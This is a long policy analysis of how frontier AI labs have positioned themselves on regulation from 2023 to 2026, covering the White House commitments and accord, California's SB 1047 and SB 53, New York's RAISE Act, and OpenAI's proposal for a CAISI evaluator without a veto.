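In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities and publish accounts of what their models could do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to study risks to society and to apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

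Some of this was already normal practice. Two months earlier, Altman had told the Senate in written testimony, reproduced in dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. Outside experts had looked for flaws, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had examined whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. The pledges mattered more for companies that had not yet done such things. Breaking a pledge could also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it is difficult to prove that a company has broken a promise this general.

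Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on their public record. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, so that score probably understates how well they protect the weights. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the companies kept their promise.

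Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. The Forum says Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In its annual report, the Forum (2025) said it had played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a lab explains how it will manage the most severe risks.

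The Frontier Model Forum can work much faster than ISO because its member companies control it. It has published a framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and decide which to adopt. Outsiders can comment but have no vote or right of appeal.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

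In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute, working with its British counterpart, tested a model from each company before release. Its staff could find problems in the models and suggest fixes, but the companies decided whether to release them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly added compulsory rules to these arrangements by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. The voluntary agreements could survive because both companies still wanted them. OpenAI (2026) noted in June that it was among the first companies to sign such agreements with both the American and British institutes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)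 reported that the American institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had shared the main points with a handful of technology companies. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, LaCasse reports, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the document. By contrast, the Forum publishes its drafts, although industry dominates it.

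### OpenAI's change of position

In its March 2025 response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for a regulatory strategy that would protect the "freedom to innovate". Labs would work voluntarily with the federal government through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department, possibly a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Participating labs would get relief from state AI laws in exchange for sharing models and knowledge.

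The 2025 plan nearly reverses the bargain of 2023. A lab could choose whether to cooperate and would receive legal protection if it did. The plan would override state law without replacing it with any mandatory federal duty, which is what a firm trying to weaken its regulator would want.

When Altman returned to the Senate two months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed European system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said that staying ahead required "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*).

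| Date | OpenAI's wording | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "licensing or registration requirements" | Approve or register models above a capability threshold |
| March 2025 | "voluntary partnership" | Work with willing labs and protect them from state laws |
| May 2025 | "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" | Set light federal rules, without prior approval |
| September 2026 | "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" | Require testing, independent assessment and incident reports |

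The 2023 and 2025 statements do not strictly contradict each other. Altman had wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and a person can support those while opposing approval for ordinary models. Cruz's question also invited a no. But licensing is a form of prior approval if the regulator can refuse a licence, and Altman did not distinguish between advanced systems and ordinary models in his reply.

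Both politics and the company had changed. In 2023 senators from both parties were discussing licences, whereas the 2025 hearing was about beating China. Goldman notes that Altman hardly mentioned safety, after dozens of mentions two years earlier. Half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024, and almost a fifth of the company now worked in sales. It is hard to know which change mattered more. OpenAI had risked little by supporting a licensing agency while Congress was unlikely to create one, but in 2025 it might get relief from state laws.

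### Standards "with or without government support"

OpenAI changed its emphasis again on 9 September 2026, after a summer of cyber incidents involving frontier models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national safety rules and for voluntary industry standards, to begin immediately "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the standards would complement federal law rather than replace it. He wanted the work to start with monitoring, so that developers could detect models acting against human intentions. He also criticised the existing system, in which "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

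Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By late September they had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs had first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

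The planners' model for the labs' authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine its members, but its power comes from federal law, which generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. The labs' authority would start without this federal support. A lab that disliked a ruling could leave, and the planners have not explained what the authority could do about it. Competitors that agreed to delay their products might also face antitrust suits, a risk that federal supervision reduces for FINRA.

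On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text states that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

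The accord originally had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it has to have its own standards in place, which the auditor will presumably check. A shared standard would make the audits much more useful. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord and may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. His permission could give such a body some official standing, but only Congress could make membership compulsory.

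### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in 2026

| Company | 2023 White House commitments | EU code of practice, 2025 | Labs' planned standards authority | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Signed | One of three planners | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Not among the planners | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Not among the planners | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Not among the planners | Signed |

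Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has changed its position least. In 2023 it wanted NIST, a government agency, to serve as a standards hub, with sector regulators that had legal powers to act on its advice. Google is now helping to build a new standards authority, but this one would be private and has no such regulators to act on its advice.

Meta has had the most influence on the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated the draft. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European code, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta appears willing to accept auditors and board committees as long as no regulator can enforce the results, although Zuckerberg told reporters that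 the accord was not "the only thing that we will ever do".

Elon Musk announced xAI, now part of SpaceX, only days before the July 2023 commitments. In 2025 the company accepted the safety chapter of the European code and criticised the other parts as harmful to innovation. Its signature on the accord also suggests some support for safety checks, but neither decision is much evidence of what sort of regulator it would want.

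Microsoft's position is the hardest to determine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch at which the others agreed on the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. Microsoft may have thought the accord too weak or too burdensome, or objected only to the wording. In December it signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary commitments that came out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. In 2023 Brad Smith wanted a licensing agency to decide whether a model could go on sale.

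## California's SB 1047: the labs and a state agency for frontier models

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill, which the California legislature passed that August, would have given frontier models their own state regulator. The labs had to respond to specific clauses about who would write the rules and who could enforce them, whereas Altman and Smith had no bill to respond to when they testified in 2023.

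The duties on developers changed less than the regulator did. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for severe dangers and when it would shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. By June the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

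The committee also stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. Developers would judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state's attorney general could sue a developer that got it wrong.

### The Frontier Model Division

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer projects. Developers would send the Division yearly certificates of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Division would publish summaries, advise the attorney general on possible violations, accredit auditors and draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. It could charge developers fees to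 cover its costs, but could spend the money only with the legislature's approval. The bill did not specify who would lead the Division.

The Division's strongest power was its guidance, which would have worked much like a regulation. Unless a developer could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance, it had to implement all "covered guidance" before it began training. This included guidance from the Division and NIST, as well as the industry's own best practices. The developer's protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could not fine anyone or order a model off the market.

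### The Board of Frontier Models

In June the Assembly committee proposed giving the Division two more powers. From 2027 the Division would update the compute thresholds, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. The Division could then decide which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The committee thought this was too much power for an unsupervised office, so it added a five-member Board of Frontier Models to direct the Division and placed both in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the Department of Technology's parent. The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.

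The auditor's certificate was the closest the bill came to a licence. The July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead required a yearly audit, and developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance. In August, legislators removed the Division from the bill, gave its main rule-making powers to GovOps and enlarged the board.

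| Feature | February | July | August, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Division in the Department of Technology | Division in GovOps, under a five-member board | GovOps, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| Safety guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Compute threshold | Fixed in the bill | Division updates it yearly from 2027 | GovOps updates it yearly from 2027, with the board's approval |
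| Audits | Optional | Yearly from 2028, with advisory guidance | Yearly from 2026, under binding rules |
| Dedicated funding | Fees on developers | Fees on developers | None |
| Fines before harm | Yes | Yes, from 2026 | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |

In the version that the California Legislature passed, the governor would appoint five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two people of any background. The industry's share fell from one seat in five to one in nine. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated.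 Staff at frontier labs often own shares in their employer, so the industry member would probably have come from a smaller company.

The board was well protected from the labs but not from politicians. Members could serve no more than eight years in a row, and whoever had appointed them could dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. A new governor could have dismissed a majority of the board and its executive officer on the first day. Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission were much harder to remove.

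GovOps would write the compute thresholds, auditing rules and safety guidance, but none of them could take effect without the board's approval. That approval was the board's only real power, since it could not write its own rules or stop a release. If the board deadlocked, the law would still have applied to the labs, because the original thresholds stayed in force until GovOps replaced them and the statute itself required the audits. Neither body could extend the law to small developers, because only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum.

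### Anthropic's case against a new agency

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, promising to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes. These included abolishing the Division and removing most penalties and orders for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred.

Anthropic's main reason was that the science was immature. It argued that pre-harm enforcement might make sense in an industry with known best practices, but in AI safety those practices were still a subject of original research. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for adding safeguards as its models became more capable. Even so, Anthropic found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. The policy was the first of its kind that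 any company had published, and it was less than a year old. Anthropic saw a "substantial risk that the bill and state agencies will simply be wrong" about how to prevent a catastrophe. Developers might then spend their effort on useless requirements, and the whole industry could get stuck with poor practices.

Anthropic also doubted that the Division would be competent or predictable, because it would have a broad, vague mandate in a fast-moving field and no first-hand experience of building frontier models. Anthropic wrote that many people reasonably feared that the Division, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", might harm startups and independent developers as well as the labs. This is close to what Moe calls political uncertainty, but Anthropic did not ask for the agency to be insulated from politics. It asked for the agency to be dropped and for GovOps to have only the power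 to raise the compute threshold, so that the law covered fewer models. A hostile governor could do little harm with this power, but a governor who thought the law too weak could not use it to strengthen the law.

Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. A developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went in it. The state could act before any harm only if the developer had no protocol, did not follow it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

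This last part would have been a considerable burden. Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. It expected deterrence to make better use of developers' knowledge than fixed rules would. Developers who were honestly sceptical of catastrophic risk could also decline to prepare for it, "at their own peril".

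There are good objections to this. Most of the risk would fall on people outside the company, and a company that has caused mass casualties may be unable to pay the damages. Anthropic itself wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. Immature science is a problem for courts as well, because after a disaster a jury would have to decide whether a protocol had met best practices that no public body had defined. Anthropic also said the proposed agency lacked experience, but the agency could not gain any unless the state created it.

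Anthropic's complaint about prescriptive rules also fits the February bill better than the July one, under which developers only had to consider the Division's guidance. Its concern about penalties was better founded. A developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but it was unclear exactly what that required. The attorney general could seek a fine without showing that anyone had been harmed. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which came to at least $10 million for a covered model, and it rose to 30 percent for later violations.

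### What Anthropic got

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Division | Done, but GovOps and the board took over its main rule-making powers |
| Let GovOps only raise the compute threshold | GovOps could move it either way |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Fines limited to harm or imminent threats; court orders available for any violation |
| Make the quality of a protocol count in judging reasonable care | Done |
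| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Done, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Remove customer checks by data-centre operators | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Kept broad, including contractors |

In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. Anthropic never quite endorsed the bill, but it came closer to doing so than OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft did.

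Anthropic still disliked that GovOps could issue binding rules for auditors, and that the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement to take "reasonable care". It worried that officials could use the auditors to bring back the detailed supervision that legislators had just removed, even though developers did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations or GovOps's guidance. The auditors would probably still have put some pressure on developers, since the attorney general could read the full audit reports and developers had to publish redacted versions.

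The other problem was court orders. In the July bill, the attorney general could seek a fine without any harm, but could get an order to modify or shut down a model only after harm or an imminent threat. The final bill reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for orders. Anthropic considered this much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers but still open to overreach. The power to seek orders without harm was also the closest the final bill came to blocking authority, since the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a release that broke the law. However, the state would have had to discover the violation in time and prove it.

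Anthropic thought the executive branch could keep the burdens manageable, and urged it not to "commandeer" the law for unrelated goals. The company wrote that prescriptive regulation might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once industry practices were better established. It came to support blocking authority in 2026, which fits that timetable.

### The other labs and Elon Musk

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Almost all of the objections from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, were to regulation at the state level. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies and engineers might leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't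 criticise a single provision of the bill".

Wiener was nearly right, but Kwon did make one argument about the regulator. He said state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts and leave both weaker. That is a fair objection to fifty state agencies, and perhaps to one. But OpenAI's letter endorsed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, rather than asking Congress for the licensing agency Altman had described a year earlier. The institute could not stop a model's release. Anthropic agreed that, in theory, national security might be best handled federally, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

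Meta objected mostly to the duties. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This resembles Anthropic's point about immature science, but an agency could write the missing standards, which was the Division's job. Sherman also complained that the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Meta released the weights of its best models, so it had more to lose than its rivals from liability for what other people did with them.

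Google complained that some requirements were not technically feasible and that the bill could punish developers who had acted responsibly. Microsoft wanted the federal government to deal with the risks the bill addressed first.

Trade associations and advocacy groups said more about the regulator itself. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of them. In March, CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already addressing the issue, and in early August it criticised the Division as a "totally new regulatory body" with an ambiguous remit. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected to the cost of following guidance from several sources and of paying fees to fund the Division. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) objected that the board would oversee the compute thresholds but nothing required anyone to raise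 them as models proved safe. Mozilla feared that this would harm open-source developers.

The August amendments are a rough test of how much the agency mattered to the bill's opponents. After legislators removed the Division and its fees from the bill, Anthropic changed its position, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. CalChamber complained in a new letter that the amendments left most of its main concerns untouched, and it listed developers' liability and the effect on open-source models first. The structure of the agency was therefore a secondary objection for most of the industry. Anthropic was the exception, possibly because it already had a protocol and expected the remaining duties to be a small burden.

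Elon Musk, who owned xAI, posted on 26 August that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, since he had long wanted AI regulated like other products that might endanger the public. He did not discuss the board or GovOps. xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so he may have liked the idea of slowing its rivals, but the bill would have applied to xAI's largest models too. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs also urged Newsom to sign the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

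### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and size. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted, he added that rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and keep pace with the technology.

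Newsom mentioned the board but did not criticise it. He also did not accept OpenAI's argument about state action, because he thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The criticism about small models was fair, because GovOps could not have regulated a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million. It could have adjusted the compute threshold every year, which partly answers the complaint about keeping pace. The obvious remedy would have been a regulator with wider powers, but California instead passed a law that has no dedicated regulator and also selects developers by size.

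### SB 53: reports without a regulator

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law does not set standards for the framework's contents.

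California divides the state's role among bodies that also have other jobs. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If someone is in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office reviews the incident reports and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. It can accept compliance with suitable federal reporting rules in place of its own. The Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether to change the thresholds, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

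Earlier drafts gave the state more power. In July 2025 the attorney general would have received the incident reports and could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee also proposed yearly audits from 2030. By September legislators had removed all of this to satisfy opponents, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. (Supporters of independent audits have since turned to separate bills on state-certified auditors.)

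SB 53 is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which called for a published protocol and penalties for dishonesty about it. It leaves out the third part, liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 is slightly stronger than transparency alone because developers can be fined for breaking their promises, but they can still promise very little.

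Anthropic supported the bill anyway. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat labs as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google and Microsoft mostly left the argument to trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, though it may have taken that position before the last changes.

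### New York's RAISE Act

New York did create a dedicated office through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a deadline Anthropic had called too short in California.

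The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It will collect information from large frontier developers, assess them, make rules and publish a yearly report, while the attorney general brings cases in court. The developers will fund the office through mandatory charges, as banks and insurers do for their supervision. This gives the office a clearer source of money than California's final board would have had, and some protection from capture, because the companies cannot choose whether to pay. But the office cannot block a model's release, and it is not independent of politicians, because the governor appoints the department's head.

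Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of the New York law when Hochul signed it, and asked for a federal one. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta founded, had campaigned against the bill. OpenAI was less united than its statement suggested, as its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that had begun campaigning to keep Bores out of Congress.

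## OpenAI's 2026 proposal: an evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI's nine-page blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would keep most of what California and New York require of developers. The law would add a test by government staff at CAISI before each major release. A developer would have to submit its model for the test but could release it whatever CAISI found.

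The 2026 proposal went much further than OpenAI's plan of March 2025, under which labs would work with the government only if they chose to. It did not go nearly as far as the system Altman described to the Senate in 2023, which would have required a model to pass tests before release.

OpenAI borrowed most of the companies' duties from SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Large developers would publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, secure their unreleased model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI did not specify, and would get no blanket protection from lawsuits. Once in place, the federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

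### A permanent CAISI

OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, with clear legal powers and enough money to test frontier models, write safety standards, certify private assessors and work with other agencies and governments. This would be a big change for a very small office. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

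In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Khan (2026) estimated that a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year. The estimate appears in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that shares the blueprint's title. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides the amount later. A permanent statute had not protected the Consumer Product Safety Commission's budget for analysis. OpenAI also asked for an appropriation, but not for income that Congress would find harder to cut, such as the charges that New York will levy on developers.

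CAISI's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. That would help a director who needed staff or secret data from another department. But OpenAI did not ask for a fixed term or any limit on dismissal, so the job would still be insecure, which has already been a problem in practice. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was filling in as director.

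CAISI would get special hiring powers to recruit quickly and pay competitively, like those of CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises chip factories. Researchers from the labs could also work temporarily in government. Khan thinks this is almost unavoidable, since hardly anyone else has the expertise, but points out that OpenAI proposed no rules on conflicts of interest or on returning to industry, both of which the Consumer Product Safety Act had covered.

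National security agencies would lend CAISI people and data, and it would get access to classified computers. The government has an advantage over private testers here, because an evaluator needs secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct. The agencies would first have to arrange security clearances and ways of sharing the data, which, Khan notes, do not yet exist in usable form.

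### The evaluation

Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what each model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained in the system the public would use. Thresholds would determine which later versions needed a new evaluation, so a lab would not have to resubmit a model after every small update.

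CAISI could then recommend changes. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The lab would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response.

Suppose CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen and recommended a stronger filter. A lab that refused would have to say so publicly, where customers, reporters and legislators could see it. If someone later used the model in an attack, a jury could also see the refusal, and the lab would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. So even without a veto, a recommendation could put considerable pressure on a lab, at least one that worried about lawsuits.

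That force depends on several details that OpenAI left out. It made the lab responsible for publishing, but did not say whether the lab must publish before release or what it could leave out. For the labs' own safety reports, OpenAI would allow redactions to protect security and trade secrets, categories that Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would have labs file a complete copy with a regulator and would assign someone to settle disputes over redactions. For a CAISI evaluation, a simpler remedy would be to make CAISI publish its own findings. It would need a legal duty to do so because, according to ABC News, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, prompting Congress to start asking why in August.

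The law would also set a deadline. If CAISI failed to finish in time because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the lab could release the model "without penalty".

The evaluation would not cover models that a lab used only internally, because it is triggered by public release. OpenAI would leave those models to periodic reviews by private, CAISI-certified assessors. It also wanted to stop federal agencies from using frontier systems without a "recognized safety evaluation". A lab with government customers might therefore wait for CAISI even after the deadline passed, unless another evaluator's test also counted as recognised.

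### Why OpenAI did not want a veto

OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules for frontier AI, and that no single lab should decide how fast the technology advances. CAISI would give reliable information to officials, who would decide on safeguards, international agreements and the pace of development. This division of labour is reasonable for questions that take years to settle, but it works badly for a single release, because Congress can't pass a law in the few weeks between an alarming test result and a launch. In the meantime the company would decide alone whether to release the model, which OpenAI said should not happen.

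OpenAI also thought a new institution had to become competent before it took on much responsibility, and that new duties should arrive gradually, each with the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. Anthropic had made a similar argument against California's Frontier Model Division in 2024. An inexperienced evaluator with a veto might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. That is a good reason to postpone a veto, but not to rule one out permanently. OpenAI wrote that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks became clearer. But it did not say who would decide when CAISI was ready, even to run the evaluations, so a government could delay them indefinitely by underfunding it.

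OpenAI also saw a danger in relying on one evaluator. Under its proposal, labs could still share models with outside researchers and testing companies before or during CAISI's review, because OpenAI wanted "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Different testers do find different flaws, but a model can have many testers and still need one agency's permission. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves drugs largely on the basis of trials that others run.

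OpenAI's most practical concern was iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. If every update meant a long wait, labs might save up their changes for a few large releases, which would be harder to assess. This concern explains the deadline and the lighter treatment of small updates, but not why a missed deadline should lead to automatic release.

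### What happens when CAISI is busy

OpenAI did not say how long the deadline should be. For comparison, President Trump's executive order on AI and security, which has the same date as the blueprint, set up a voluntary scheme in which the government may get access to a new model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

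Suppose that Congress also chose 30 days, that CAISI has three teams that each need 30 days to evaluate one model, and that labs submit eight covered models on the same day. By day 30, CAISI has evaluated three models, and the labs can release the other five without an evaluation.

| Rule and staffing | Evaluated before release | Released without evaluation | Last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, 30-day limit | 3 | 5 | Day 30 |
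| Six teams, 30-day limit | 6 | 2 | Day 30 |
| Eight teams, 30-day limit | 8 | 0 | Day 30 |
| Three teams, 60-day limit | 6 | 2 | Day 60 |
| Three teams, 90-day limit | 8 | 0 | Day 90 |
| Three teams, release waits for the evaluation | 8 | 0 | Day 90 |

Three teams could evaluate about 36 models over a whole year, so the problem is eight models arriving close together. If they arrived 45 days apart, a single team could evaluate them all on time. To evaluate them within 30 days during a rush, CAISI would need eight teams. Most of those teams would have little to do for the rest of the year, and Congress would probably not pay for them. But rushes are likely, because labs often time their releases to compete with each other. A lab that wanted to avoid an evaluation could also submit its model when it knew CAISI was busy.

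A longer limit lets CAISI evaluate more models but makes labs wait longer. With a 60-day limit, each team can evaluate two models, which leaves two of the eight unevaluated. With a 90-day limit, CAISI can evaluate all eight, but labs release the last two three months after submitting them.

If release had to wait for the evaluation, the eight models would come out on the same days as under the 90-day limit. The two rules would lead to different release dates only if more models were submitted in the rush. With ten submissions, the 90-day limit would allow one model to be released without an evaluation, while the waiting rule would delay that model until day 120.

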